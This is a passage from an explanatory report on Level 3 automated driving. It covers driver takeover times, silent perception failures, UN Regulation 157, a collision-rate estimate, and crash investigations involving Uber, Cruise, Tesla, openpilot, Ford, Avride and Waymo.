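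Drivers react more slowly to takeover requests when they are busy with another task. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people and found that multitasking lengthened reactions to mandatory requests. In a meta-analysis of 93 studies, cited by Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks), reaction times averaged 3.12 seconds for drivers whose eyes and hands were busy and 2.54 seconds for drivers with no other task. A car at 130 km/h travels about 21 metres in the extra 0.58 seconds.

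After touching the wheel or the brake, a driver still needs time to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, a simulator study of 540 takeovers, drivers pressed the takeover button after an average of 3.12 seconds, and all of them did so within 5.55 seconds. They then needed another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control, and the slowest needed 21.2 seconds. The average total is about seven seconds. If the two times were unrelated, ten seconds would be only about one standard deviation above that average, so a fair number of takeovers would have taken longer than ten seconds.

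*Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter, 2025) describes an earlier simulator study in which drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation switched off, and up to 40 seconds to drive stably again. The drivers could not predict when it would switch off, which contributed to the delay. At 130 km/h, a car travels 1.4 kilometres in 40 seconds.

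In their review, Liang and colleagues found recommendations that a car give the driver anywhere from 5 to 15 seconds to take over. Many experiments use seven, but some of the reviewed studies suggest that this is too short for most drivers in real takeovers. When Liang and colleagues subtracted the measured takeover times from the recommended allowances, an average of six seconds remained for drivers to understand the situation and maneuver. More time helps only up to a point, because a driver who gets a request long before any visible problem may take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. The car can allow that much time only if it detects early enough that the driver will have to take over.

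### Failures without a request

Most experiments on silent failures test Level 2 systems, where the driver is supposed to be watching the road, so drivers would probably perform worse at Level 3, where they don't have to watch it.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) exposed each of 48 drivers to six silent failures on a simulated city route. In each failure, the car neither reacted to a hazard nor gave a warning. The hazards included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle and a parked car suddenly pulling out. The drivers had practiced with one such failure beforehand, yet they didn't take over in 32 of the 218 events analyzed, or about 15 percent.

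The drivers took control an average of 1.1 seconds before the collision would have happened. Wang and colleagues counted any takeover before the collision as a success and did not simulate what followed, so some of the successes may have come too late to prevent a crash. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h that starts braking at 6 metres per second squared when a stationary object is 1.1 seconds away still hits it at about 11 km/h.

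Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds later when something initially hid the hazard. Darkness and obstructions also impair camera networks, so drivers may be slowest to take over when the car's perception is least reliable. Some drivers had a head-up display that drew boxes around the objects the car had detected, so they could tell from a missing box that the car had missed a pedestrian. These drivers rated their awareness of the situation higher, but the type of display had no clear direct effect on whether drivers took over. A Level 3 driver who is watching a film would not be looking at the display.

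Steering failures give similar results. Louw, Kuo and colleagues had 30 drivers each experience 12 failures on a simulated motorway at 70 mph (113 km/h). In each, the automation switched off and turned the wheel by 0.2 degrees, and only a symbol on the dashboard changed. All the drivers eventually resumed control, after an average of 1.5 seconds when they were only watching the road and its message signs, and 2.2 seconds when they were also doing a touchscreen task. (The paper's text swaps these two averages.) The car strayed into another lane in 50 of 356 cases, 35 of them during the touchscreen task.

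Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, studied 20 people in a simulated car that gradually drifted off a bend. The participants kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and they left the road in 0.25 percent of trials. Mole and colleagues used the results to predict what would happen if a car stopped steering on a typical real bend. On a motorway bend at 70 mph, the car would leave its lane after 2.7 seconds. Under conditions as favorable as those in the experiment, about 1 percent of failures would end with the car leaving its lane. If drivers responded one second later, more than 75 percent would.

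A one-second delay is realistic. Mole and colleagues cite research in which drivers who had never experienced a takeover responded about a second later than those who had. Individual drivers also varied more from trial to trial than they differed from one another, so choosing or training good drivers would leave most of the variation.

Participants in these experiments usually know that failures are coming. Louw, Kuo and colleagues told drivers about the failures in the instructions. The drivers' average response time fell from 2.2 seconds at the first failure in a series to 1.6 at the third. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulator study in which the car heads for a motorcycle, the researchers told participants that the system might cause collisions and that participants would need to intervene. Car owners who have driven for months without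 a failure have much less reason to expect one. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, cites a study in which 75 percent of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) shows that drivers' expectations affect whether they take over in time. On a test track, 76 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes while following another car, which then changed lanes to reveal either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 39 percent) crashed into the object while looking at it. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. The drivers who crashed did not realize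 in time that they had to act.

### What the car must do for ten seconds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows automated lane keeping only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The car must issue a takeover request for planned events, such as the end of the motorway, and for unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings or a load falling from a truck. It must also switch off whatever the driver is watching on its built-in screens.

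The driver then normally has ten seconds to respond, while the car keeps driving and must handle every situation, including its own failures. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a minimal risk maneuver. It must aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared during this maneuver, according to the regulation's text as quoted in The Autopian's *Level 3 Autonomy Is Confusing Garbage*. If a collision is so close that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't prevent it, the car must carry out an emergency maneuver by itself, so under the regulation the driver has no role in a sudden emergency.

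The table compares these rules with a "sudden reveal", in which the vehicle ahead swerves around a stopped truck. In the assumed scenario, the automated car follows two seconds behind, and the vehicle ahead leaves the lane two seconds before it would have hit the truck, so the truck is then four seconds away from the automated car.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled in ten seconds | 167 m | 361 m |
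| Further distance to stop at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Distance to the truck when it comes into view | 67 m | 144 m |
| Distance the car needs for an emergency stop | 31 m | 127 m |
| Impact speed if a driver starts braking after 2.72 seconds | 17 km/h | 99 km/h |

The emergency stop calculation uses a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, as in the earlier examples. At 130 km/h, the automated car can stop without the driver's help, with less than half a second to spare. If the vehicle ahead swerves one second later, the automated car hits the truck at 53 km/h even if its perception works perfectly.

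In the original example, a driver with an average takeover time hits the truck at 99 km/h, even if the car requests a takeover the instant the truck comes into view. *Were they in the loop* (Louw, Madigan and colleagues, 2016) recommends directing a driver's attention to a hazard at least six seconds ahead, two seconds more than this scenario allows. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) tested takeovers in a simulator at 90 km/h with a stationary vehicle ahead, and a high proportion of drivers collided. The researchers describe their scene as a demanding stress case, so its collision rate doesn't apply to routine takeovers.

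Missy Cummings, whose account of brittleness appeared earlier, lists several perception problems that lead to takeovers at short notice, according to Urgent Communications' *Vehicle-human handover at Level 3 still an unsolved challenge*. They differ greatly in how much warning they allow:

- **Losing the lane.** Faded markings, rain or a low sun can leave a camera system unsure of the car's position. An automated-driving engineer interviewed by The Autopian estimates that most systems can extrapolate the lane for about three seconds, and for up to 30 seconds with the help of satellite positioning and a vehicle to follow. A ten-second request is often feasible here.
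- **Missing an obstacle.** Cummings's example is the sudden reveal, which has contributed to several Tesla crashes. If the car misses the truck altogether, it doesn't issue a request at all.
- **Detecting an obstacle that isn't there.** A lidar may register a floating plastic bag as a solid object, and the car brakes hard before the driver can do anything about it.

Ten seconds is a reasonable time to allow a driver to take over at many limits that the car can foresee, although Hua and colleagues cite research suggesting that it may be too short for someone reading or using a tablet. The car can still request a takeover late if it is late to recognize a foreseeable limit. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, which tested two real cars, requests came on average about half a second before the cars left their lane.

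### Suddenness, frequency and permission to look away

The evidence on perception and on drivers can now be combined. The expected number of collisions per hour from undetected or late-detected failures is

*f* × *u* × *h* × *r*,

where

- *f* is how often per hour the local model becomes seriously wrong about the lane ahead;
- *u* is the share of those failures that the car detects too late for a takeover, or never detects;
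- *h* is the share of the remaining cases in which there is a real hazard that the car has to avoid;
- *r* is the share of those hazards that end in a collision because nobody, and no other system, intervenes in time.

Here *f* counts harmless failures too, unlike the λ used earlier, which counted only dangerous ones.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that perception fails once in 100 hours, that one in five failures is detected too late or not at all, and that one in 1,000 of those coincides with a hazard. That gives two dangerous situations per million hours. Suppose also that 30 percent of these situations end in a collision if the driver is watching, close to the 28 percent on the test track, and 90 percent if the driver is looking away. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 200 hours a year would then have 12 collisions a year if the drivers were watching and 36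 if they were looking away.

Sudden failures increase both *u* and *r* because they leave the monitor less time to detect the failure and the driver less time to respond. More frequent failures increase *f*, so the monitor or the driver has to prevent a collision more often. Permission to look away increases *r* because a driver who is looking elsewhere may not notice the truck. The factors multiply, so moderate changes in several of them can greatly increase the number of collisions. If failures become three times as frequent and the car detects 40% of them instead of 80%, *u* rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and there are nine times as many collisions, assuming *r* stays the same.

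The least certain number is *h*. A value of one in 1,000 assumes that failures and hazards coincide by chance. But a brittle network may fail because of the hazard itself, such as a truck with an unusual load, and then the two always occur together. If 1 percent of the undetected failures are of this kind, *h* rises from 0.001 to about 0.011, and the fleet has about eleven times as many collisions. A developer therefore can't take *h* from general traffic statistics, and has to measure each share among the cases that remain after the previous step.

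Better perception can also make drivers less attentive. The Autopian points out that the more capable a Level 2 system is, the less its driver feels the need to watch it. In the formula, a lower *f* may come with a higher *r*. Because *r* can't exceed 1, complacency can cancel a small improvement in perception but not a large one. If failures become ten times rarer and *r* rises from 0.3 to 1, collisions still fall to a third of their former number.

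### The case for Level 3

Supporters of Level 3 can reply that its designers never intended the driver to respond to a sudden failure. UN Regulation 157 assigns emergencies to the car, and the ten-second request is for conditions that change slowly. On this view, researchers should ask whether the car can handle sudden events by itself within a narrow ODD.

That is much easier at low speed. At 60 km/h, the car needs to perceive a stopped truck only 31 metres ahead, where the truck fills far more of the camera image and returns many more lidar points than at 127 metres. In the sudden reveal, the car has more than twice the distance it needs. A collision at 60 km/h also has about a fifth of the energy of one at 130 km/h. According to Hua and colleagues, the Level 3 systems from Honda, Mercedes-Benz and BMW operated only up to 50 or 60 km/h, on divided highways and mainly in traffic jams. Divided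 highways have no oncoming traffic in the same carriageway and normally no pedestrians, so *h* should be lower than on a city street.

Redundant sensors can reduce *f* and *u*, and an emergency brake with its own simple perception can reduce *r*. If such a brake prevented nine out of ten collisions that happen while the driver is looking away, *r* in the illustrative calculation would fall from 0.9 to 0.09. The fleet would then have about four collisions a year instead of 36, which is fewer than the 12 it would have with watching drivers and no such brake. This estimate depends on the brake working in the scenes where the main system fails, which is hard to demonstrate.

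The car's ability to stop also matters when a driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. Hua and colleagues cite a study that found a sleeping rate of 3.38 percent during Level 3 driving. If the driver doesn't respond, the Mercedes-Benz system switches on the hazard lights, stops the car in its lane and calls the emergency services. In slow traffic, the vehicles behind have time to react.

This defense is convincing for a traffic-jam system, but each part of it weakens as speed rises. At 130 km/h, the same sudden reveal leaves almost no margin, and stopping in the lane is far more dangerous. The 2023 text of the regulation allows a lane change during the minimal risk maneuver, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. To change lanes, the car must reliably perceive traffic beside and behind it, but it may be stopping because its perception has become unreliable.

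### Whether to skip Level 3

Some critics want carmakers to go straight from Level 2 to Level 4. The engineer interviewed by The Autopian calls Level 3 "hot garbage, and potentially incredibly dangerous". The objection is that manufacturers tell drivers they needn't pay attention but still rely on them to take over within seconds. The Autopian adds that nobody has clearly defined a successful handover.

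There is also an economic argument against relying on a driver to take over. Tellis found that Level 3 needs nearly the same sensing as Level 4, so a manufacturer could pay most of the cost of Level 4 and still have a product that depends on a distracted person. A little more work could remove that dependence.

The argument from sudden failures does not show that Level 2 is safer. United Nations rules for driver-assistance systems leave responsibility with the driver, but a Level 2 system may have worse perception and need not detect its own failures. Suppose its perception fails once in ten hours, it detects none of these failures, and the other values stay as they were for a watching driver. The fleet would then have 600 collisions a year, compared with 36 in the Level 3 example. These numbers are again illustrative, but they show that a watching driver can't make up for much worse perception.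 The comparison favors Level 2 only if the two cars perceive about equally well and the Level 2 driver actually watches.

The argument doesn't favor Level 4 as such, either. A Level 4 car has no driver to rely on, so a silent failure is at least as dangerous there as at Level 3. With the same sensors, software, speed and roads, *f*, *u* and *h* would be the same. Level 4 has an advantage when the car detects a failure, because the car can reach a safe state even if the passenger is asleep. Level 4 also prevents the developer from relying on a person who may not respond.

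This suggests a stricter condition for Level 3 instead of a ban. For sudden failures, the developer should assume that the driver won't help, and show that the car is safe enough anyway. A traffic-jam system might meet that condition at 60 km/h. At 130 km/h, a car that met it would already have the perception needed for Level 4 on the same roads, and the driver would only have to take over at limits that the car had recognized well in advance. In either case, the developer would have to know how often perception fails in real traffic and how many of those failures the car misses. A British proposal of May 2026 to amend UN Regulation 157, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, but a silent failure that caused no incident would still go unreported.

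## Crash investigations and fleet records

A perception failure that harms nobody usually leaves no public record. After a crash, however, investigators can sometimes obtain the car's log and compare what the software detected with what was on the road. The best-documented cases involve test vehicles and robotaxis, which do all the driving on approved routes, or driver-assistance systems, which rely on a driver to watch the road. The crashes described here show how perception failures develop outside the laboratory, although none involved a Level 3 car.

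### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

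The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it reported no sensor faults. Its radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 108 metres away. At that speed, the car would have needed about 43 metres to stop, assuming the same braking and delay as in the earlier examples.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
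| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and unknown object | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

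Uber's software based each prediction on the object's past positions and on a typical goal for its class. Whenever the class changed, it discarded those positions. A single position gives no speed or direction, so the software usually treated the newly classified object as stationary. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person crosses a lane of that road in about three seconds, so this prediction soon became badly wrong.

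When the software kept one class long enough to collect new positions, the goal it assumed for that class caused a different error. Vehicles and bicycles usually follow their lane, so the software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the left lane, beside the car. It could have predicted from her movement that she would cross if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one because, according to the NTSB, its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk.

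In this case of flicker, the car kept tracking an object at Herzberg's position until the crash. A test that counted only missed detections would therefore have counted more than five seconds of tracking as successful detection.

The software recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. The operator got no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car sounded an alert, planned a gentle slowdown and hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognized the emergency would have cut the impact speed to about 28 km/h, ignoring the time brakes take to build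 up force.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. Herzberg appears in the dashcam video only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour could see much farther than the video suggests.

Volvo had equipped the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars could have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. This supports the case for an independent safety system, but the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it doesn't show that Volvo's system would have recognized her that night.

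Uber then changed its software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changes, and to brake even when a collision is unavoidable. The company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber could fix the failure once it knew about it, but its test fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times without Uber fixing the problem.

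### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless robotaxi that belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi ran her over, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the other by the engineering firm Exponent.

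The robotaxi had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute. About five seconds before it hit her, its predictions for her and the other car were consistent with the two colliding, but the software did not consider collisions between other road users. The other car hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. Less than a second after that first impact, the robotaxi stopped tracking her reliably and from then on recognized her only intermittently.

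The woman entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when immediate braking would still have avoided contact. The robotaxi sent a braking command about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h). It was no longer tracking her, and braked because it had detected occupied space ahead, which it treated as a possible person. A check for any solid object therefore worked after the more detailed recognition had failed, but too late to prevent the collision.

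The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, although the pedestrian was under the car. It responded by pulling over, its version of a minimal risk maneuver. The car started moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The robotaxi's side camera showed the pedestrian's lower legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but neither classified nor tracked them. A front wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated the spin as a traction problem and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, by which time it was already pulling over.

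Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. That fits the robotaxi's approach to the crossing, but not the last two seconds in Koopman's timeline. Exponent also found no hardware or software fault, but acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

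Bloomfield and Rushby call accidents like this system failures, in which components that each meet their requirements interact in a way nobody anticipated. Pulling over is a sensible response to a minor side impact, but it was dangerous here because the local model was wrong. A Level 3 car that stops itself after an unanswered takeover request runs the same risk.

The case also shows how much public records depend on what a company discloses. The Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company's meetings with officials the next day. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permit three weeks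 later.

### Crashes into stopped vehicles

Several recent US investigations concern cars that hit a vehicle stopped in their lane, like the broken-down truck in the earlier examples. All involve Level 2 systems, so the driver should have been watching the road.

The clearest evidence of a perception failure comes from NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility, described earlier. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) states that Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and that in each of them the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Glare or airborne particles had impaired the cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, any camera alert came only immediately before impact, so the monitor failed in the same conditions as the perception system. NHTSA suspects that its count omits some crashes because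 of limitations in how Tesla recorded and labeled its data.

The cause is less certain in crashes involving openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. The company comma.ai sells a camera device that runs openpilot and connects to cars from other manufacturers. NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 30,000 of these devices in September 2026, as Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*. In five crashes, cars with the devices hit stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Three people died and 11 were injured. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" those vehicles.

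In one of the fatal crashes, a Toyota in Louisiana apparently hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, according to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report. Two passengers in the Toyota's back seat died. The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by other developers.

Three things make it hard to blame perception:

- A device that is switched on may not be in control of the car, as 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026) points out.
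- On some cars openpilot only steers, while the manufacturer's own cruise control handles the braking.
- Comma.ai limits how hard openpilot can brake. The software could therefore detect a stopped car correctly and still hit it.

To separate these explanations, investigators would need a log of what openpilot detected, what it commanded and which system controlled the brakes.

Investigators know more about the drivers in two fatal crashes in 2024 that involved Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that a Ford in San Antonio hit a stationary car at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) and another in Philadelphia hit two stationary cars at 72.4 mph (117 km/h). Both crashes happened at night, and in each, neither the driver nor the Ford braked. In both cases, a vehicle ahead of the Ford had swerved around a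 stationary car moments before, making these real examples of the "sudden reveal" described earlier.

The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired, was speeding and had probably been using a phone. But the NTSB also found that the cars' collision avoidance systems likely couldn't have handled either scene. Ford's driver monitoring didn't make up for this, because a brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. It also couldn't distinguish a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight.

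### Avride and its recall

Avride operates automated cars in Texas, some on Uber, with an operator in the driver's seat. In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after 16 crashes involving cars from its fleet of about 200. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) reports that videos show the cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. The crashes caused property damage and allegedly one minor injury.

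A video shows what the car did but not what was in its local model. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the report to the regulator, describes a crash in Austin in April 2026. An Avride car approached a work truck blocking its lane, signaled, and hit a pickup in the next lane while moving over at 11 mph. The car had evidently detected the truck, but it may have missed the pickup, misjudged the pickup's speed, or detected it correctly and expected it to yield. The first two would be perception errors, and the third would be a prediction or planning error.

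Avride recalled all 223 of its systems in August 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) attributes the recall to conditions in which the software may carry out "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". This description fits any of the three explanations. Avride had already updated the software between January and April to restrict sideways movements and block lane changes when it predicts a conflict. Like a guard, such restrictions can prevent crashes without correcting the underlying error. The recall covers only sideways maneuvers, so it does not explain why cars also hit objects in their own lane.

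The recall report also states that the maneuvers could begin with too little warning for the operator to prevent a collision. These operators were supposed to be watching the road as part of their job, whereas a Level 3 driver may be reading.

### Assigning a cause

A crash often has several causes, and removing any one of them might have prevented it. In Tempe, the outcome could have been different if the software had consistently classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, if Volvo's emergency braking had been on, or if the operator had been watching, so it makes little sense to say perception caused a certain percentage of that crash.

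A better test is to replay the log with one thing corrected. Investigators can give the planning software the true positions and classes of all objects and see whether the simulated car still crashes. If it doesn't, the perception error was necessary for the crash. They can then keep the perception error and correct the planner, or add a simulated driver who brakes after a realistic delay. But this requires a detailed log, ground truth and a working copy of the software, which usually only the developer has. The NTSB found that critical information about crashes remains inconsistent and often inaccessible to investigators without federal requirements to record data from Level 2 systems.

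In *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, Cummings sorted California crashes from 2022 and 2023 by cause into four categories: perception, planning, being struck from behind, and unexpected actions by others. These categories help to show where problems occur, but they can overlap. If a car brakes for an object that isn't there and is hit by the driver behind, the outcome is "struck from behind" but the cause is "perception". A count based on outcomes would understate the role of perception.

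The cause of a crash can be impossible to identify from the outside. In an earlier Cruise crash, in March 2023, a car ran into the back of an articulated bus. *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by Cummings in IEEE Spectrum, recounts the company's explanation that the software had estimated where the back of the bus was from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected lidar data that correctly showed the bus. An onlooker could see only that the car failed to brake. The log showed that the software had discarded a correct sensor reading, which is the risk of fusion described at the start with the radar echo from the truck.

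NHTSA (2026) sorted 144 frontal crashes of automated vehicles by what the vehicle hit. In 111 of them it was a stationary object, in 21 a pedestrian or animal, and in 12 a parked vehicle. The stationary objects include debris, chains, cables and automatic gate arms. Thin or low objects like these cover few pixels and return few lidar points, so perception is a plausible cause. But the planner might instead have classified a piece of debris as safe to drive over, like the cardboard box in the earlier example. The counts also don't show whether such crashes are common, because they don't include how often the cars avoided similar objects.

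### Phantom braking

Phantom braking is hard braking for no apparent reason. IEEE Spectrum reports that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it from owners of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y. It also occurs in ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking. Two NHTSA documents titled *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* list 44 complaints in one investigation (2024) and 106 in another (2025).

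A driver's complaint about sudden braking rarely establishes the cause. An obvious explanation is that the car detected an object that wasn't there. But it may have detected a real vehicle in the next lane and wrongly predicted that it would cut in, or braked for a real hazard that the driver didn't notice. Only the car's log could show which of these happened.

Complaints don't give a failure rate either. If one driver in 100 reports an incident, 758 complaints represent about 76,000 incidents, or about 7,600 if one in ten does. To turn either number into a rate, an analyst needs the distance driven with the system on. Complaints are more useful for discovering a problem, especially one that rarely causes a crash. They are also biased towards phantom objects, because drivers notice sudden braking but have no reason to notice an object that the car missed without consequences.

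According to IEEE Spectrum, self-driving cars have rear-end collisions at roughly twice the rate of human drivers. Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Needless braking may explain part of this pattern. But automated cars also drive mostly in cities, where rear-end collisions are common, and their operators have to report minor bumps that human drivers often settle privately.

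The complaints also matter for the proposed guards, because an independent emergency brake will cause some needless stops. Uber's one-second pause was meant to avoid such stops, but it removed the protection when the car needed it.

### What a good driving record can show

Waymo, which runs the largest US robotaxi service, compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. A 2025 comparison by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year. They found that Waymo's cars had 92 percent fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury (95 percent confidence interval: 39 to 99 percent).

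That interval is wide because serious crashes are rare. Suppose the benchmark predicts 13 serious crashes and the fleet has two. The best estimate is a reduction of 85 percent, but even if the benchmark is exactly right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 98 percent. The result would still be strong evidence that the fleet does better than the benchmark.

A record like this is also indirect evidence about perception. A driverless car can't avoid pedestrians reliably if it often fails to detect them, and nobody on board can brake for it. The record includes scenes that no test designer thought of, failures that affect several sensors at once, and the real frequency of every hazard. Laboratory tests and simulations have to assume much of this. The total crash rate also sets an upper limit on the rate of crashes caused by perception, regardless of how the network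 works internally. If a fleet has two serious crashes in 50 million miles, its true rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at most one in about 8 million miles, and the rate of serious crashes caused by perception can't be higher than that.

This argument is stronger than many critics allow. In the cities and conditions where the fleet drives, it may matter little whether anyone can specify what a pedestrian is, as long as the cars rarely hit one. But the argument supports only a limited claim, for several reasons.

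A robotaxi record from city streets doesn't show that the same sensors can detect a stopped truck from 127 metres away at 130 km/h. Even a move between cities can change the operational domain, since one city may have articulated buses and another may not.

**Software changes.** A fleet's recorded miles were driven with many versions of the software. As calculated earlier, even a small doubt about whether a new version is as safe as the old one can require millions of additional test miles. A long record of successful updates reduces that doubt, but it can't rule out a new weakness.

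A robotaxi fleet's record reflects the performance of both the cars and the staff who assist them remotely. These staff are unlikely to prevent a sudden collision, as the Cruise case shows, but they can help a car that has stopped because it can't interpret a scene. A private car without such a service might have to ask its driver for help.

Fatal crashes are so rare that most fleets can't measure how often they occur. If a fleet drove 50 million miles without a death, its true rate could still be as high as six deaths per 100 million miles (the 95% upper bound by the rule of three), more than five times the US average.

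Weak perception doesn't always show up in crash records. A cautious planner can compensate for it by driving slowly and keeping long gaps, and other drivers avoid collisions that the automated car would have caused. A developer who then raises the speed may find that perception was worse than the crash record suggested. To estimate that risk, the developer has to count perception errors directly, including the harmless ones.

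### Checking a fix in service

A car can also break an important rule many times without causing a crash. US traffic laws require drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past such buses, and the company filed a recall in December 2025. It had finished updating the software in the affected cars on November 17.

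On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, noting that most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation had happened after the update. The agency also wants to identify what caused the incidents.

Faulty perception is only one possible cause. A car might fail to recognize a school bus's flashing lights or stop arm, but it might also recognize both and apply the wrong rule, or stop correctly and then set off too soon. According to NHTSA, the recall was meant to make the car remain stationary. That wording would fit a car that sets off too soon, but it doesn't establish the cause. An update that improves detection of red lights won't help if the cars already detect them.

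The incident count alone doesn't show whether the update made things better or worse, because the period after the update may have been longer and the fleet may have grown. Suppose there were 10 incidents in 1,000 encounters with stopped school buses before an update and 20 in 10,000 afterwards. Two thirds of the incidents would have happened after the update, even though the update had cut the rate from 1 percent to 0.2 percent.

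To check a fix properly, a developer therefore has to count encounters as well as incidents. If Waymo wanted to show that its cars pass fewer than one stopped school bus in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a violation. It would also have to count encounters that nobody reported, by searching the cars' recordings for stopped buses. If that search relied on the same perception software, it could miss the buses that the cars had failed to recognize.

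A low injury rate would not have revealed this problem, because passing a stopped bus is harmless unless a child steps out. A developer who relied on crashes alone would have to wait for an injury. Counts of traffic violations and near misses provide evidence much sooner, if they are complete and each type of incident can realistically lead to harm.

### The commercial record of Level 3

Level 3 has a much shorter record. Honda introduced it in 2021 in 100 cars leased in Japan. Mercedes-Benz began selling its system in Germany in 2022 and later offered it in California and Nevada. BMW followed in Germany in 2024.

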